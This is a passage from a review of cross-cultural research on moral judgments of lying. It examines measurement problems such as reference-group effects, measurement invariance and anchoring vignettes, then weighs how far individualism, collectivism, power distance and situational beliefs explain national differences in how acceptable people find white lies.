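These participants might have been repeating stereotypes about the other country. So Heine and colleagues also analyzed how 1,164 Canadians and 551 Japanese people answered standard questionnaires that mentioned no comparison group. Within Canada, people of Asian descent scored as more group-minded and less independent than people of European descent. Within Japan, people who had spent time in the West scored as more independent and less group-minded than those who had not. But Canadians scored higher than Japanese people on both independence and group-mindedness.

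The same effect could distort answers to "I am an honest person" or "I rarely lie". A woman who tells two white lies a day may consider herself honest if her friends tell five and dishonest if they tell none.

Ratings of a story could also differ because people use the scale differently. According to one of the theories that Heine and colleagues draw on, people set the ends of a scale to fit the range of cases they expect. Someone who often hears about fraud and bribery may use "very bad" only for those, and call a small lie "somewhat bad" without being any more tolerant of it than someone elsewhere who calls it "bad".

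Stories are still less vulnerable to these problems than general questions. Heine and colleagues cite research by Peng, Nisbett and Wong, who compared Chinese and American values. Ratings of abstract values had almost no relation to the predictions of experts on the two cultures, but answers about concrete scenarios matched them. Peng and colleagues also suggested that people may value what they feel they lack. Americans, for example, rated humility as more important than Chinese participants did. A researcher who relied on those ratings would expect Americans to approve of modesty lies more than Chinese people do.

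*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* questions whether the effect is serious, using three large international datasets in which people rated their own social and economic status. People in richer countries rated themselves considerably higher on average. If people compared themselves only with their neighbors, average ratings should be unrelated to national wealth.

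That shows that comparisons with neighbors do not remove all differences between countries, but Heine and colleagues did not claim that they do. The comparisons could still shrink a difference. People also have some idea of how rich their country is compared with others, while few know how often foreigners praise gifts they dislike, so the objection is stronger for wealth than for lying.

### Measurement invariance

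Researchers often average several stories to measure one attitude, such as leniency towards white lies. Before comparing the averages, they should check that the stories measure this attitude in the same way in each country. The usual test treats each rating as follows:

rating = starting point + weight × leniency + chance

Each story has its own starting point and weight. The starting point is the rating a person of average leniency would give the story, and the weight is how much the rating rises with each extra unit of leniency.

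The test has three main levels. The first, configural invariance, requires the same stories to belong together in each country, so that people who excuse the lie about the scarf also tend to excuse the lie about the haircut. The second, metric invariance, also requires ratings of each story to reflect leniency equally strongly in every country. Researchers can then compare how strongly leniency is related to something else, such as age. The third, scalar invariance, also requires equally lenient people in different countries to give each story the same rating on average. Researchers can safely compare national averages only at this level.

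Suppose that in country B, criticizing a gift is an unusually serious insult. Its people are no more lenient about white lies in general than people in country A, but they rate the lie in the scarf story 0.6 points higher. Averaging that story with one other would make country B seem 0.3 points more lenient, while averaging it with 26 others would reduce the error to about 0.02 points.

#### The Irish students

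The seven-country project shows that even the first level can fail. Its 27 stories fell into four kinds of lie, but in the Irish sample two of these, self-serving lies in private life and self-serving lies at work, merged into a single factor. Irish students who excused one kind tended to excuse the other, so consistently that the analysis could not separate the two attitudes.

The researchers continued to treat the four kinds of lies as separate. But Irish and Polish averages for selfish lies at work may not measure quite the same attitude. Perhaps for this reason, Dominguez Espinosa's later analysis of lies to a supervisor left out only the 169 Irish students.

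The problem doesn't affect the contrast between lies for oneself and lies for others, and chance may have played a part in it, because 169 people is a small sample for sorting 27 stories into groups. The seven-country study had enough stories to reveal the problem, while the three-country survey, with only two stories for each kind of lie, could hardly test for it.

### Translation and the choice of stories

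Back-translation catches many errors, such as a dropped "not", but is worse at catching differences in tone. If the Mandarin word for "bad" sounds harsher than the English one, a second translator will still turn it back into "bad", and Chinese participants may avoid that rating for reasons unrelated to the lie. A skilled back-translator may also guess what a clumsy sentence was meant to say and repair it, which hides the fault in the translation.

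To check whether two language versions are equivalent, researchers can give bilingual people one of them at random. If they are, both groups should give about the same ratings. Researchers can also ask a few participants in each country to explain the questions in their own words. Because the meaning of "to lie" varies (see the previous section), they can leave the verb out, as the seven-country project did.

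An accurately translated story can still seem odd. Where people normally open presents after the guests have left, a friend who asks "Do you like it?" while Anna unwraps the scarf is behaving strangely. Participants may then judge the friend as well as the lie. Researchers in the three-country study tried to prevent this by having colleagues in all three places work on the scenarios together. In the seven-country project, researchers also asked students how typical the liar's behavior was, which could help identify stories that were familiar in one country but strange in another.

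Relying on two stories is risky even when both are familiar. In the three-country survey, older adults were more lenient about self-serving lies only because of the story about the affair. If both stories had been about theft, the researchers would probably have found no age difference.

In Cantarero and Szarota's Polish experiment, moral judgments were only loosely consistent across the four stories, with a reliability of 0.65 on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent. By a standard formula, a score from two such stories would have a reliability of about 0.48. Using more stories would improve reliability, but it would also lengthen the questionnaire and tire participants.

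#### Whose lie is it?

Researchers also have to decide which country the liar comes from. In the three-country survey, participants judged only characters from their own country. But if Canadian and Chinese participants both expect more tact from a Chinese character, their ratings will differ even though their standards are the same.

The seven-country project called the liar "person A" in every country, but participants probably still pictured someone from their own country. The filmed conversations had the opposite problem, since the Chinese and German participants were judging Canadians.

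The better solution is to have people in each country judge characters from both countries, much as the experiment about selling excavators varied the buyer's nationality.

### Who takes part

Many of these studies use students to represent a whole country. This makes comparisons less reliable because the difference between students and other adults varies by country. In the three-country survey, students and older adults in China rated modesty lies similarly, while in Canada their ratings were far apart.

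The choice of age group can reverse a result. In that survey, adults in China rated white lies more favorably overall than Canadians did. But a study comparing Canadian students with older Chinese people would have found the opposite, because in both countries only the students rated these lies positively.

Student samples can also differ from one another. In the seven-country project, women made up 79% of the Mexican sample and 55% of the Irish one. The researchers also dropped 137 of the original 1,482 participants, mostly because they had left questions unanswered, and people who skip questions about lying may not be typical.

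Researchers can adjust statistically for age, gender and education, but only if each sample varies enough in these traits. It's better to recruit several kinds of people in each country, as the researchers did for the five-country die-rolling experiment described in Behavioral Scientist.

### Studying many countries at once

Even with good samples, a comparison of two countries can't show why their ratings differ. Canada and China differ in wealth, schooling, religion, law and politics as well as in collectivism, and any of these could explain a difference in ratings. Adding Singapore helped, but three countries are still too few to separate these influences.

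With many countries, researchers can use a multilevel analysis, which keeps differences between people apart from differences between countries. A simple version looks like this:

rating = overall average + a × (person's collectivism compared with compatriots) + b × (country's average collectivism) + other influences

Here *a* shows whether group-minded people are more lenient than their compatriots, and *b* shows whether more collectivist countries are more lenient. The two can have opposite signs, as the results for deception did in *Culture and Deception in Business Negotiations*.

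Researchers have used multilevel designs to study lying, but hardly ever to study the lies that interest people most in this debate. The negotiation study also counted bribery, and Storm's analysis of the European Values Study combined lying with other kinds of cheating. Nobody seems to have collected ratings of white lies or modesty lies in several dozen countries. Researchers would need about 29 countries to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two national averages.

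Even that would not remove response styles, since these also vary from country to country.

### Anchoring vignettes

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) describes a way to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. People rate themselves and then rate several imaginary people on the same scale. Because everyone reads about the same imaginary people, differences in those ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale, and researchers can use them to correct the self-ratings.

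King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese participants reported having more say than the Mexicans did, although Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office, which Chinese people could not do. Participants also answered the same question about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. One of them, Moses, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence".

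In China, 40% of participants rated their own influence below that of Moses. After the correction, the Mexicans came out ahead.

For a rating of a lie, the anchors could be two other acts, such as stealing from a colleague and returning a lost wallet. A simplified version of the correction is:

corrected rating = (lie − theft) ÷ (wallet − theft)

Suppose the three groups in the first table also agree about the anchors. Group A rates the theft -2 and the wallet +2, Group B rates them -1.5 and +2.5, and Group C rates them -1 and +1. The corrected rating for the white lie is then 0.25 in all three groups, which correctly shows that they hold the same view of it.

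#### Whether the method suits lying

The method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the anchors as for the ratings researchers want to correct, and that everyone sees each anchor as representing the same level. The second assumption is reasonable for Moses, whose lack of influence is part of the story, but much more doubtful for theft. If people in one country really think stealing from a colleague is less serious, the correction will treat their opinion as a difference in how they use the scale.

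Anchoring vignettes would work better for questions such as "How often do you lie?" or "How honest are you?" than for moral ratings. Participants could rate a man who tells one white lie a week and another who tells five a day, and the number of lies each man tells would be the same for every participant.

Political scientists have continued to use the method. *Anchoring vignettes as a diagnostic tool for cross-national incomparability of survey measures* applies it to voters' positions on the left-right scale in nine European countries and identifies countries where people use the scale differently. No published study seems to use the method to compare judgments of lying.

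### Which findings hold up best

The most robust findings are about how people in one country rank different lies. The same people rate both lies, in the same language and on the same scale, so a habit of giving high or moderate scores can't easily change which lie they rate as more acceptable. The best example is the finding that lies told for others are more acceptable than lies told for oneself, especially because the Polish experiment found this with closely matched stories. The main remaining risk is that the stories differ in something besides the motive.

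Links between people's characteristics and their ratings within a country are also fairly trustworthy. In each of the seven countries, for instance, students who saw a lie as more helpful judged it more favorably. Heine and colleagues stress that comparisons within a group remain valid because its members share a standard. Response styles can still create some false links, since a person who tends to choose high numbers will do so on both questions.

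The next kind of evidence is a difference between countries in which answer people prefer. If people in one country prefer the white lie and people in another prefer the blunt truth, neither Group B's habit nor Group C's could have produced the disagreement. For example, Chinese adults in 2001 rated a modest denial positively and the truth negatively, which is hard to explain by cautious or generous scoring. That doesn't establish whether the result still holds or whether it applies to stories about adults. A difference in how strongly people prefer an answer is weaker evidence, because Group C's habit can create one.

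The weakest findings are comparisons of absolute ratings, such as a claim that adults in one country rate white lies half a point higher than adults in another. A ranking of countries by tolerance of lying would rest entirely on such comparisons. Any of the problems above could produce a half-point gap, and few of the studies tested for measurement invariance or corrected for response styles.

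## How well individualism and collectivism explain the differences

Where a difference between two countries is probably real, the usual explanation is that people in collectivist countries are more tolerant of lying, at least when a lie keeps relations smooth. This explanation has some support for white lies, but in the best direct test it accounts for only a small part of the gap between countries.

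### The argument and its predictions

The argument is that collectivists care more than individualists about harmony and face, so they should be more lenient toward lies that protect either. The weak point is the step from valuing harmony to accepting lies. Someone who cares about harmony may think it depends on trust, and therefore on honesty. People can also often preserve harmony without lying, by saying nothing or changing the subject.

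If the argument is right, it has different implications for each kind of lie:

| Kind of lie | Reason for a collectivist to excuse it | Expected rating from collectivists |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | It saves the listener's face | More favorable |
| Modesty lie | The speaker avoids standing out from the group | More favorable |
| Group-protecting lie | The speaker carries out a duty to the group | More favorable, at least when outsiders bear the cost |
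| Self-serving lie | None | No more favorable, and perhaps harsher if the victim is an insider |

The argument also leads to three predictions. Within a country, people with higher collectivism scores should rate the first three kinds of lie more favorably than people with lower scores do. Average ratings should be more favorable in more collectivist countries. And if collectivism explains the gap between two countries, the gap should shrink when researchers compare people with the same collectivism score. Any of these predictions could be true without the others, so a difference between China and Canada supports only the second.

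### The best direct test

The survey of adults in Canada, Singapore and China is the best direct test because it measured collectivism and judgments of lies in the same people. Participants rated how often 30 statements were true of them, from 1 (never or almost never) to 6 (always). Eighteen of the statements measured collectivism and covered seeking advice, keeping harmony and staying close to people.

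The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups is accounted for by a third factor, here collectivism. This amount, called the indirect effect, is how much more collectivist the Chinese participants were than the others, multiplied by how much more favorably people within the same group rated white lies for each extra point of collectivism. To use invented numbers, if the Chinese participants scored 0.2 points higher on collectivism, and each extra point went with a rating 0.35 points higher, the indirect effect would be 0.07. The rest of the gap is called the direct effect, which means only that collectivism scores don't account for it.

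The researchers combined Canada and Singapore, whose collectivism scores did not differ significantly, and compared them with China:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

0.441 = 0.371 + 0.070

Collectivism accounted for about 16% of the gap in ratings of white lies (0.070 ÷ 0.441). The confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from 0.022 to 0.134, or roughly 5% to 30% of the gap.

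The true share of the gap that collectivism explains could be somewhat larger, because questionnaires measure collectivism imperfectly, which usually makes its effect look smaller. This questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.77, and a simple correction for that would raise the share to about a fifth, still leaving most of the gap unexplained.

The link among individuals was also weak. After adjusting for country and age, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on collectivism rated white lies about 0.13 standard deviations more favorably. The researchers found no clear sign that the strength of the link differed between countries.

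#### Why the result does not prove a cause

The researchers measured everything once, so they couldn't see whether collectivism came before approval of white lies. People who think white lies are fine may come to describe themselves as keepers of harmony. Participants also judged the lies before answering questions about themselves, so the stories could have influenced their self-descriptions. If the researchers had treated approval of white lies as the cause and collectivism as the result, they might well have found a significant indirect effect too.

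A third factor could also affect both collectivism and approval of white lies. Age is one possibility, because students scored higher than older adults on collectivism and were also more favorable to white lies. The link among individuals remained after the researchers adjusted for age, but they don't mention adjusting for it in the mediation analysis, so the 16% may be a little too high. Agreeableness is another possibility, since agreeable people might both value harmony and dislike hurting a friend's feelings.

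An experiment would be better evidence. *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism* (Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier, 2002) describes priming, a technique that briefly draws people's attention to one outlook or the other. In one version, participants read a short paragraph and circle either words such as "I" and "me" or words such as "we" and "us". Researchers could randomly assign people to one of the two tasks and then ask them to rate white lies. More favorable ratings from the "we" group would suggest that thinking about one's group makes these lies seem better, but would not show that growing up in a collectivist society has the same effect.

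#### Modesty lies

In the three-country survey, neither collectivism nor individualism scores predicted how people rated modesty lies. The argument that individualism and collectivism explain cultural differences had seemed strongest for these lies, which have produced some of the clearest differences between China and Canada.

Part of the reason may be the questionnaire, which counts competitiveness as individualist even though people can compete to bring honor to their family. Chinese participants did not score significantly lower than Canadians on individualism, which is odd if the scale measures individualism as researchers usually understand it. Earlier studies of children and adolescents did find that those with higher collectivism scores approved more of modesty lies.

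But the same collectivism items did predict ratings of white lies, so they must have some value. Perhaps modesty in China is more like a rule of good manners. If schools teach nearly everyone that it is wrong to boast, people may approve of a modest denial however group-minded they are. Approval would then differ between countries without being related to collectivism within them. The explanation would still be cultural, but it would involve a specific norm rather than collectivism in general.

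Collectivism didn't predict ratings of self-serving lies either, as the argument implies. But Chinese participants judged these lies less harshly than Canadians did, which the argument doesn't explain.

### Who gains from the lie

The National Communication Association describes a study from Hong Kong, Hawai'i and the mainland United States that gives the argument more support, though it asked about willingness to lie. The study measured whether people see themselves as independent or as connected to others, instead of inferring this from where they lived.

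Group-minded participants were more motivated to deceive overall, but they were more willing to deceive for others than for themselves. Independent participants were more willing to deceive for themselves.

We would expect this reversal if group-minded people care about what a lie does for others and are not fond of lying in general. But each group compared two kinds of lie, so we can't tell from the result whether independent people were more willing than group-minded people to lie for their own benefit.

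The two groups also disagreed about what was deceptive. When someone dodged a question about a co-worker's awful clothes by asking about lunch, the independent participants rated the reply as highly deceptive, while the group-minded participants rated it as not deceptive at all. Some of the group-minded participants' greater willingness may therefore have come from not seeing the answers as deceptive, rather than from thinking that deception is acceptable.

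### Countries and individuals

A pattern across countries does not necessarily hold among the people within each country. In the invented example below, three people in each of two countries have a collectivism score and a rating of how acceptable they find a lie.

| | Collectivism | Acceptability of the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Country A, person 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Country A, person 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Country A, person 3 | 4 | 1 |
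| Country B, person 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Country B, person 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Country B, person 3 | 6 | 3 |

Country B is more collectivist on average (5 against 3) and more tolerant of the lie (4 against 2). But in both countries, the more collectivist a person is, the less acceptable they find the lie. Something else about country B must be raising everyone's tolerance. Perhaps its officials are corrupt and people have to lie to get ordinary things done.

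This problem appears in real data. In the eight-culture negotiation study, collectivist cultures reported more deception but collectivist individuals reported less. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2013), in *Societal-Level Versus Individual-Level Predictions of Ethical Behavior*, found the opposite pattern. They asked 16,229 business professionals in 48 societies how acceptable their co-workers would consider various ways of gaining influence at work. Some of these were self-serving, such as blaming others for one's mistakes or taking credit for their work. Within a society, people with more collectivist values gave the self-serving tactics higher ratings, but more collectivist societies gave them lower ratings.

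The difference between societies is not very robust. It appeared only when the analysis included both collectivism and individualism. Ralston and colleagues also tried seven other published sets of scores in place of their own country averages, and none significantly predicted the ratings of self-serving tactics. Many of the tactics aren't lies, and participants were guessing what their colleagues thought. Still, two large studies with opposite patterns are a good reason not to infer anything about individuals from a country's average, or the reverse.

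People within a country also differ widely in how collectivist they are. In the same study, the 48 societies' average collectivism scores ranged from 3.80 to 4.58, while individual scores ranged from 0.89 to 6.36. Ralston and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 90% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

A person's values may also matter more in some societies than in others. *Interactive effects of levels of individualism–collectivism on cooperation*, a meta-analysis that combined the results of 201 studies, found that people's own collectivism was more closely related to their cooperation at work in collectivist societies than in individualist ones. Acting on group-minded values may be easier when everyone else does. Nobody seems to have tested across enough countries whether the same pattern holds for judgments of lies.

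### How different the countries really are

The argument also holds only if the countries differ in collectivism, which researchers often assume without checking. Many rely on scores that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede published in 1980 from surveys of employees of one multinational company. Hofstede warned that the scores could not explain how individuals behave and that they reflected conditions in the 1970s.

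Oyserman and colleagues combined 50 studies that compared people in other countries with Americans or, in a few cases, Canadians. The table shows the differences, in standard deviations, for some of the countries with more than one study.

| Country | More collectivist than North Americans by | Less individualist than North Americans by |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| China | 0.66 | 0.46 |
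| Hong Kong | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| Poland | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.16 |
| South Korea | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.39 |
| Japan | -0.06 | 0.25 |
| Germany | -0.07 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

China and Taiwan fit the common view that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but Japan and Korea do not. The Japanese participants were, if anything, slightly less collectivist than the North Americans. So if Japanese or Korean adults do judge some lies more leniently than Americans, it isn't safe to attribute this to collectivism. Most of these comparisons used students, who may differ from other people in their country.

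Even the Chinese figure would predict only a small gap in ratings of lies. In the three-country survey, each additional standard deviation of collectivism went with white-lie ratings 0.13 standard deviations higher. If that relationship holds here and Chinese people are 0.66 standard deviations more collectivist, the expected gap is 0.66 × 0.13, or about 0.09 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in everyday life.

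#### What the questionnaires measure

Oyserman and colleagues found 27 distinct questionnaires. Most collectivism scales included a sense of duty to one's group, but only 57% had any items on harmony, which the argument about lying depends on.

The choice of questionnaire items can change the measured difference in collectivism. Chinese participants were 0.98 standard deviations more collectivist than Americans when the questionnaire included items about harmony, but only 0.23 when it didn't. Items about seeking advice and feeling close to others made this difference smaller.

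Defenders of the argument can therefore reasonably reply to the disappointing mediation result that the three-country survey may have diluted the part of collectivism that matters for white lies by averaging harmony together with advice and closeness. Analyzing the harmony items separately would be a fairer test. But harmony doesn't always distinguish East Asians from Americans. Japanese participants scored 0.13 standard deviations lower than Americans on collectivism in studies whose questionnaires included harmony, but 0.30 higher in studies that left it out.

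Fiske (2002), in *Using Individualism and Collectivism to Compare Cultures*, argues that if small changes in the questionnaire or the sample give such different results, the two concepts themselves may not be valid. A milder conclusion would be that "collectivism" is a loose name for several things, such as duty, harmony and closeness, that don't always go together. Researchers would then do better to measure the one they have in mind.

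Individualism and collectivism also don't seem to be opposites. Across 46 countries, how much a country differed from the United States in individualism was unrelated to how much it differed in collectivism. Researchers who measure only individualism and treat a low score as collectivism may therefore misclassify countries.

#### Popularity and evidence

The idea's popularity can make it look better supported than it is. *Opposite Ends of the Same Stick?* cites a review of more than 500 studies of culture at work, which found that individualism and collectivism accounted for about 88% of the reported effects of culture. The figure may be that high because these two matter most, or because researchers rarely study other aspects of culture.

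In negotiation research, individualism seems to be prominent in large part because researchers use it so often. Schoen (2020), in *Lacking pluralism?*, collected 113 findings based on the two best-known sets of cultural scores. Of these, 82 were based on Hofstede's individualism score, while some of the other scores had produced none. Researchers had linked high individualism to both competitive and cooperative negotiating, and had linked low individualism to both as well. Schoen counted only significant results and confirmed hypotheses, so the contradictions are not just failures to find an effect.

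### Countries that do not fit

Several results don't fit the usual labels of individualist and collectivist. Euro-Americans were more accepting of lies than Ecuadorians, and Finns fell midway between Americans and Chinese people. The Germans in Canada preferred blunt truths, but Canadians, who are also usually labeled individualist, had no clear preference. Singaporeans rated white lies and modesty lies much as Canadians did.

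Researchers usually class Singapore as collectivist, but the Singaporeans in the survey scored no higher on collectivism than the Canadians, and both groups scored lower than the Chinese participants. All three countries roughly fit what individualism and collectivism would predict when researchers use these measured scores instead of the usual labels.

Collectivism could still explain some of the differences despite the German result, because two individualist countries can differ for other reasons. But the German preference for blunt truths was large, which suggests that those other reasons can matter at least as much as collectivism.

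The results from Ecuador and Finland are harder to reconcile with individualism and collectivism, even if the argument applies only to lies that help others or keep the peace, as its defenders often say. That limit is a fair response to studies that lump all lies together, but Ecuadorians were less accepting of white lies in particular, and the Finns resembled the Chinese group most closely on well-meant lies, where an individualist country should have differed from China. Better measures of individualism may not help much either. The Euro-Americans did score higher than the Ecuadorians on independence, and in the one study of Finland in Oyserman and colleagues' review, Americans were not more individualistic than Finns.

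Another defense divides individualism and collectivism each into a horizontal and a vertical type. In a horizontal culture, people see one another as equals, while in a vertical culture they accept differences in rank. A vertical collectivist might think it wrong to lie to a superior but right to lie for the family, and a horizontal collectivist might be kind to everyone in the group. Differences between Ecuador and China could then reflect different types of collectivism.

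This may be right, but it also lets the argument fit almost any result. With four types of culture and several kinds of lie, researchers can usually find a combination that matches what they observed. The argument would be more convincing if they first measured the types and predicted which lies people in each type of culture would excuse.

Oyserman and Lee (2008) point out that findings from two-country comparisons are more believable when other researchers replicate them with different measures. Repeated studies of how people judge lying have often produced conflicting results. For example, the Chinese students in McLeod's study judged lying more leniently than Canadians did, while those in Bai's study judged it more strictly than Americans did.

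### Power distance and respect for authority

Power distance might explain some of the cases that collectivism doesn't. Ecuadorians scored higher on it than Euro-Americans, and someone who thinks superiors deserve obedience may also think they deserve the truth.

Dominguez Espinosa reports a link between power distance and harsher judgments of lies to a supervisor, and respect for authority accounted for that link. In the three-country survey, however, collectivism left most of the gap in white-lie ratings unexplained. Both studies are mediation analyses of answers collected at one time, so neither can prove a cause.

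It also doesn't show that power distance makes people stricter about lying in general, because all the lies were to a boss. A lie to a friend about a haircut, for example, doesn't involve authority. The Ecuadorian results cover a wider range of lies, so respect for authority may not explain them.

China is another difficulty. It has high power distance, but its adults were more lenient than Canadians about all three kinds of lie in the three-country survey. The researchers suggested that power distance might explain this, since people used to seeing the powerful conceal things may become more tolerant of lies.

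That is the opposite of the explanation for the supervisor study. Both could be true if people in societies with high power distance condemn lies told to superiors but get used to lies told by them. But if high power distance can explain both strictness and leniency, it doesn't explain much until researchers specify who is lying to whom. Researchers could test this simply by varying the ranks of the two characters. People with more respect for authority should object more when a junior employee lies to a manager than when the manager lies to the employee.

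### Directness

Directness is a simpler explanation for judgments of white lies. Whether people find a blunt truth normal or rude may depend on how directly they usually speak. This would fit the German preference for blunt truths.

Speaking plainly is hard to separate from individualism because some researchers treat it as part of individualism. About a fifth of the individualism scales that Oyserman and colleagues examined included items such as "I always state my opinions very clearly." If a score on one of these scales predicts judgments of white lies, we can't tell whether the reason is individualism or just a habit of speaking plainly. Power distance is similarly hard to separate from collectivism, since 17% of the collectivism scales included respect for hierarchy.

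People who speak indirectly don't necessarily need to lie. The National Communication Association gives the example of a Japanese businessperson whose American colleague has given a poor presentation and asks for an opinion. The businessperson replies that the colleague tried her best and that this is what counts, which avoids the question and may be true. Most white-lie stories offer only a lie and a blunt truth, so participants who would prefer an evasive answer have to choose between two answers they wouldn't give. Their rating of the lie may partly reflect the lack of a better option.

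So far there is little direct evidence that directness explains the differences. The study with the German participants did not measure it. It explained little in Kim's comparison of Koreans and Americans, but that comparison was about what counts as deceptive rather than what is acceptable. Measuring directness and harmony separately would help, as would adding an evasive answer to the usual two. If directness explains the differences, people who value harmony but speak plainly should still prefer the blunt truth.

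### Social mobility

Social mobility is another possible explanation, and it doesn't depend on how much people value harmony, authority or plain speech. In *The cultural dynamics of rewarding honesty and punishing deception*, Wang and Leung ran five experiments on how people respond to honesty and deception. Americans rewarded honesty more than they punished deception, while East Asians did both about equally. Two of the experiments linked this difference to social mobility, which is greater in the United States.

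One possible reason is that someone who can easily find new friends or business partners has less need to punish a liar, because they can leave. Where people stay in the same relationships for years, punishing a liar may be the only way to stop the lying. Wang and Leung studied rewards and punishments, not how acceptable people find white lies. But if the ease of leaving a relationship affects how people treat a liar, people in two countries could respond to lies differently while valuing honesty equally.

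## Whether the differences lie in values or in situations

Two people can care equally about honesty and still disagree about a lie because they expect different consequences. Suppose one participant approves of Anna's praise for the ugly scarf and another doesn't. The one who approves may care less about honesty, or may expect the truth to hurt Anna's friend for weeks while the other participant expects the friend to laugh and exchange the scarf. Most explanations of why countries judge lies differently, including collectivism, assume that people in those countries care about different things.

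Values here are how much weight people give to honesty and to other people's feelings. The situation is what they expect to happen, such as how much the truth would hurt and whether the listener would discover the lie.

### An old argument about moral disagreement

In 1939, the psychologist Karl Duncker raised this problem for moral disagreement in general. Ragsdale, in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, explains Duncker's example of lending money at interest, which people in biblical times condemned as usury and most people now accept. Early borrowers were usually in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Modern borrowers often use loans to make a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to get a share. Duncker saw these as "two different meanings of money-lending each of which receives its specific valuation", rather than a change in ethical principle.

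The social psychologist Solomon Asch wrote in 1952 that moral relativism depends on people attaching "different and opposed evaluations" to the identical situation. Showing that two societies judge the same outward act differently isn't enough. Where nearly everyone praises gifts, for example, "I don't like it" may sound to the giver like "I don't like you", so participants there would be rating a harsher remark than participants elsewhere.

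The philosopher Richard Brandt nevertheless thought that some moral disagreements are basic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, he studied the Hopi people of the American Southwest, looking for moral disagreements with white Americans that no difference in factual belief could explain. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to a string and played with them so roughly that few survived long, and one informant said that nobody objected. Brandt checked whether the Hopi believed that animals feel no pain or that they are rewarded after death. The Hopi believed neither, and he concluded that there was a "basic difference of attitude".

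Michele Moody-Adams later used Duncker's idea against Brandt. If every practice has a meaning specific to its culture, she argued, we can never be sure two cultures are disagreeing about the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that careful observation and interviews can make us reasonably sure. Otherwise, nobody could use evidence to show that disagreements are shallow either.

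Studies of white lies rarely include Brandt's step. Researchers ask participants how good or bad Anna's answer was, but seldom ask what they thought the truth would do to her friend.

### Why ratings alone can't decide

A simple model shows the difficulty:

acceptability = *a* × harm prevented − *b* × cost of being deceived

The harm prevented is how much the truth would have hurt. The cost of being deceived is what the listener loses by believing the lie, such as the chance to change out of an unflattering suit before an interview. The weights *a* and *b* represent a person's values, while the harm and the cost represent how that person sees the situation. In the invented example below, people in three countries judge the same white lie.

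| | *a* | Harm prevented | *b* | Cost of being deceived | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 − 2 = +1 |
| Country B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 − 2 = -1 |
| Country C | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 − 4 = -1 |

Suppose people in three cultures, A, B and C, judge the same lie. People in B have the same values as people in A but expect the truth to do little harm. People in C expect as much harm as people in A do but mind deception twice as much. If people in B and C give the lie the same rating, a researcher who has only the ratings can't tell which group differs from A in its values and which differs in the harm it expects.

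A researcher could separate the two explanations by stating the facts in the story. If everyone reads that the truth would hurt the friend badly (3 points of harm), the rating in B rises to +1 and the rating in C stays at -1. Raising the harm of being deceived from 2 to 3 would also work, because it lowers the rating by one point in B and by two in C.

The Spanish and Mexican participants who combined the details of a lie additively judged roughly as this model assumes. But the Mexicans' stricter view of lies to strangers could mean that they gave more weight to a stranger's interests, or that they imagined the stranger losing more.

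The model leaves out people who think a lie is wrong whatever its consequences. Levine and Schweitzer (2014), in *Are liars ethical?*, found signs of this view among Americans. Participants judged people who had lied or told the truth in a game played for small sums. They gave a higher moral rating to someone whose lie cost the liar 25 cents and gained a partner a dollar than to someone who told the truth and kept the money (5.03 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale). But in a later experiment, participants thought it immoral to tell a lie that neither helped nor harmed the partner. The model would need a fixed penalty for lying to account for this, and the size of that penalty could also differ between countries.

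### Unnecessary harm

One principle about kind lies that people in different countries might share comes from American research. In *Community standards of deception* (2022), the psychologist Emma Levine found that people consider deception ethical when they think it prevents unnecessary harm. Harm is unnecessary if the truth would hurt now and do the listener little good later, because they could not learn from it or act on it.

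In one experiment, Levine varied both features and asked whether lying or telling the truth was more ethical. The percentages below are calculated from figures in *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy* (Jensen, Levine and colleagues, 2023).

| Would the truth hurt now? | Would it be useful later? | Said lying was more ethical |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 66.7% |
| No | No | 19.0% |
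| Yes | Yes | 10.9% |
| No | Yes | 6.0% |

Pain alone excused very little. When the truth would hurt but also help, only about one participant in nine preferred the lie.

Chicago Booth, where Levine works, describes another scenario, in which a manager has a list of people to lay off within a month and an employee on the list asks for news on a Friday afternoon. Just under 23% of participants said the manager could lie, but 52% said so when the employee was getting married the next day. Levine also identified eight kinds of case in which most people accept deception, including lies to people who are emotionally fragile, near death or unable to understand the truth, and lies about trivial things or things the listener can't change. A majority accepted a lie that prevented unnecessary harm even when they imagined being the person deceived.

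People in two countries could share this principle and still rate a white lie differently if they disagreed about how useful the truth would be. But the principle doesn't explain every judgment even among Americans, since a third of Levine's participants preferred the truth in the case most favorable to lying.

These expectations can also be wrong. Jensen and colleagues cite several studies in which speakers overestimated the harm of telling the truth and underestimated its benefits. If speakers in one country make this mistake more often, they will tell more white lies even if they value honesty as much as speakers elsewhere.

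#### Evidence from other countries

The seven-country project gives the principle some support, because students in every country judged a lie more favorably if they thought it was meant to help. The Polish study of feedback to cooks also suggests that people take the listener's sensitivity into account. But neither study varied how useful the truth would be, the factor that made the biggest difference among Americans. Nobody seems to have repeated Levine's experiment in several countries.

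Good intentions also may not count everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2016 study by Barrett and colleagues that compared eight traditional small-scale societies and two Western ones. A person's intentions strongly affected moral judgments in some of these societies, including both Western ones, but had little or no effect in others. The study wasn't specifically about lying, but where intentions count for little, meaning well does much less to excuse a white lie.

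### Telling patients that they are dying

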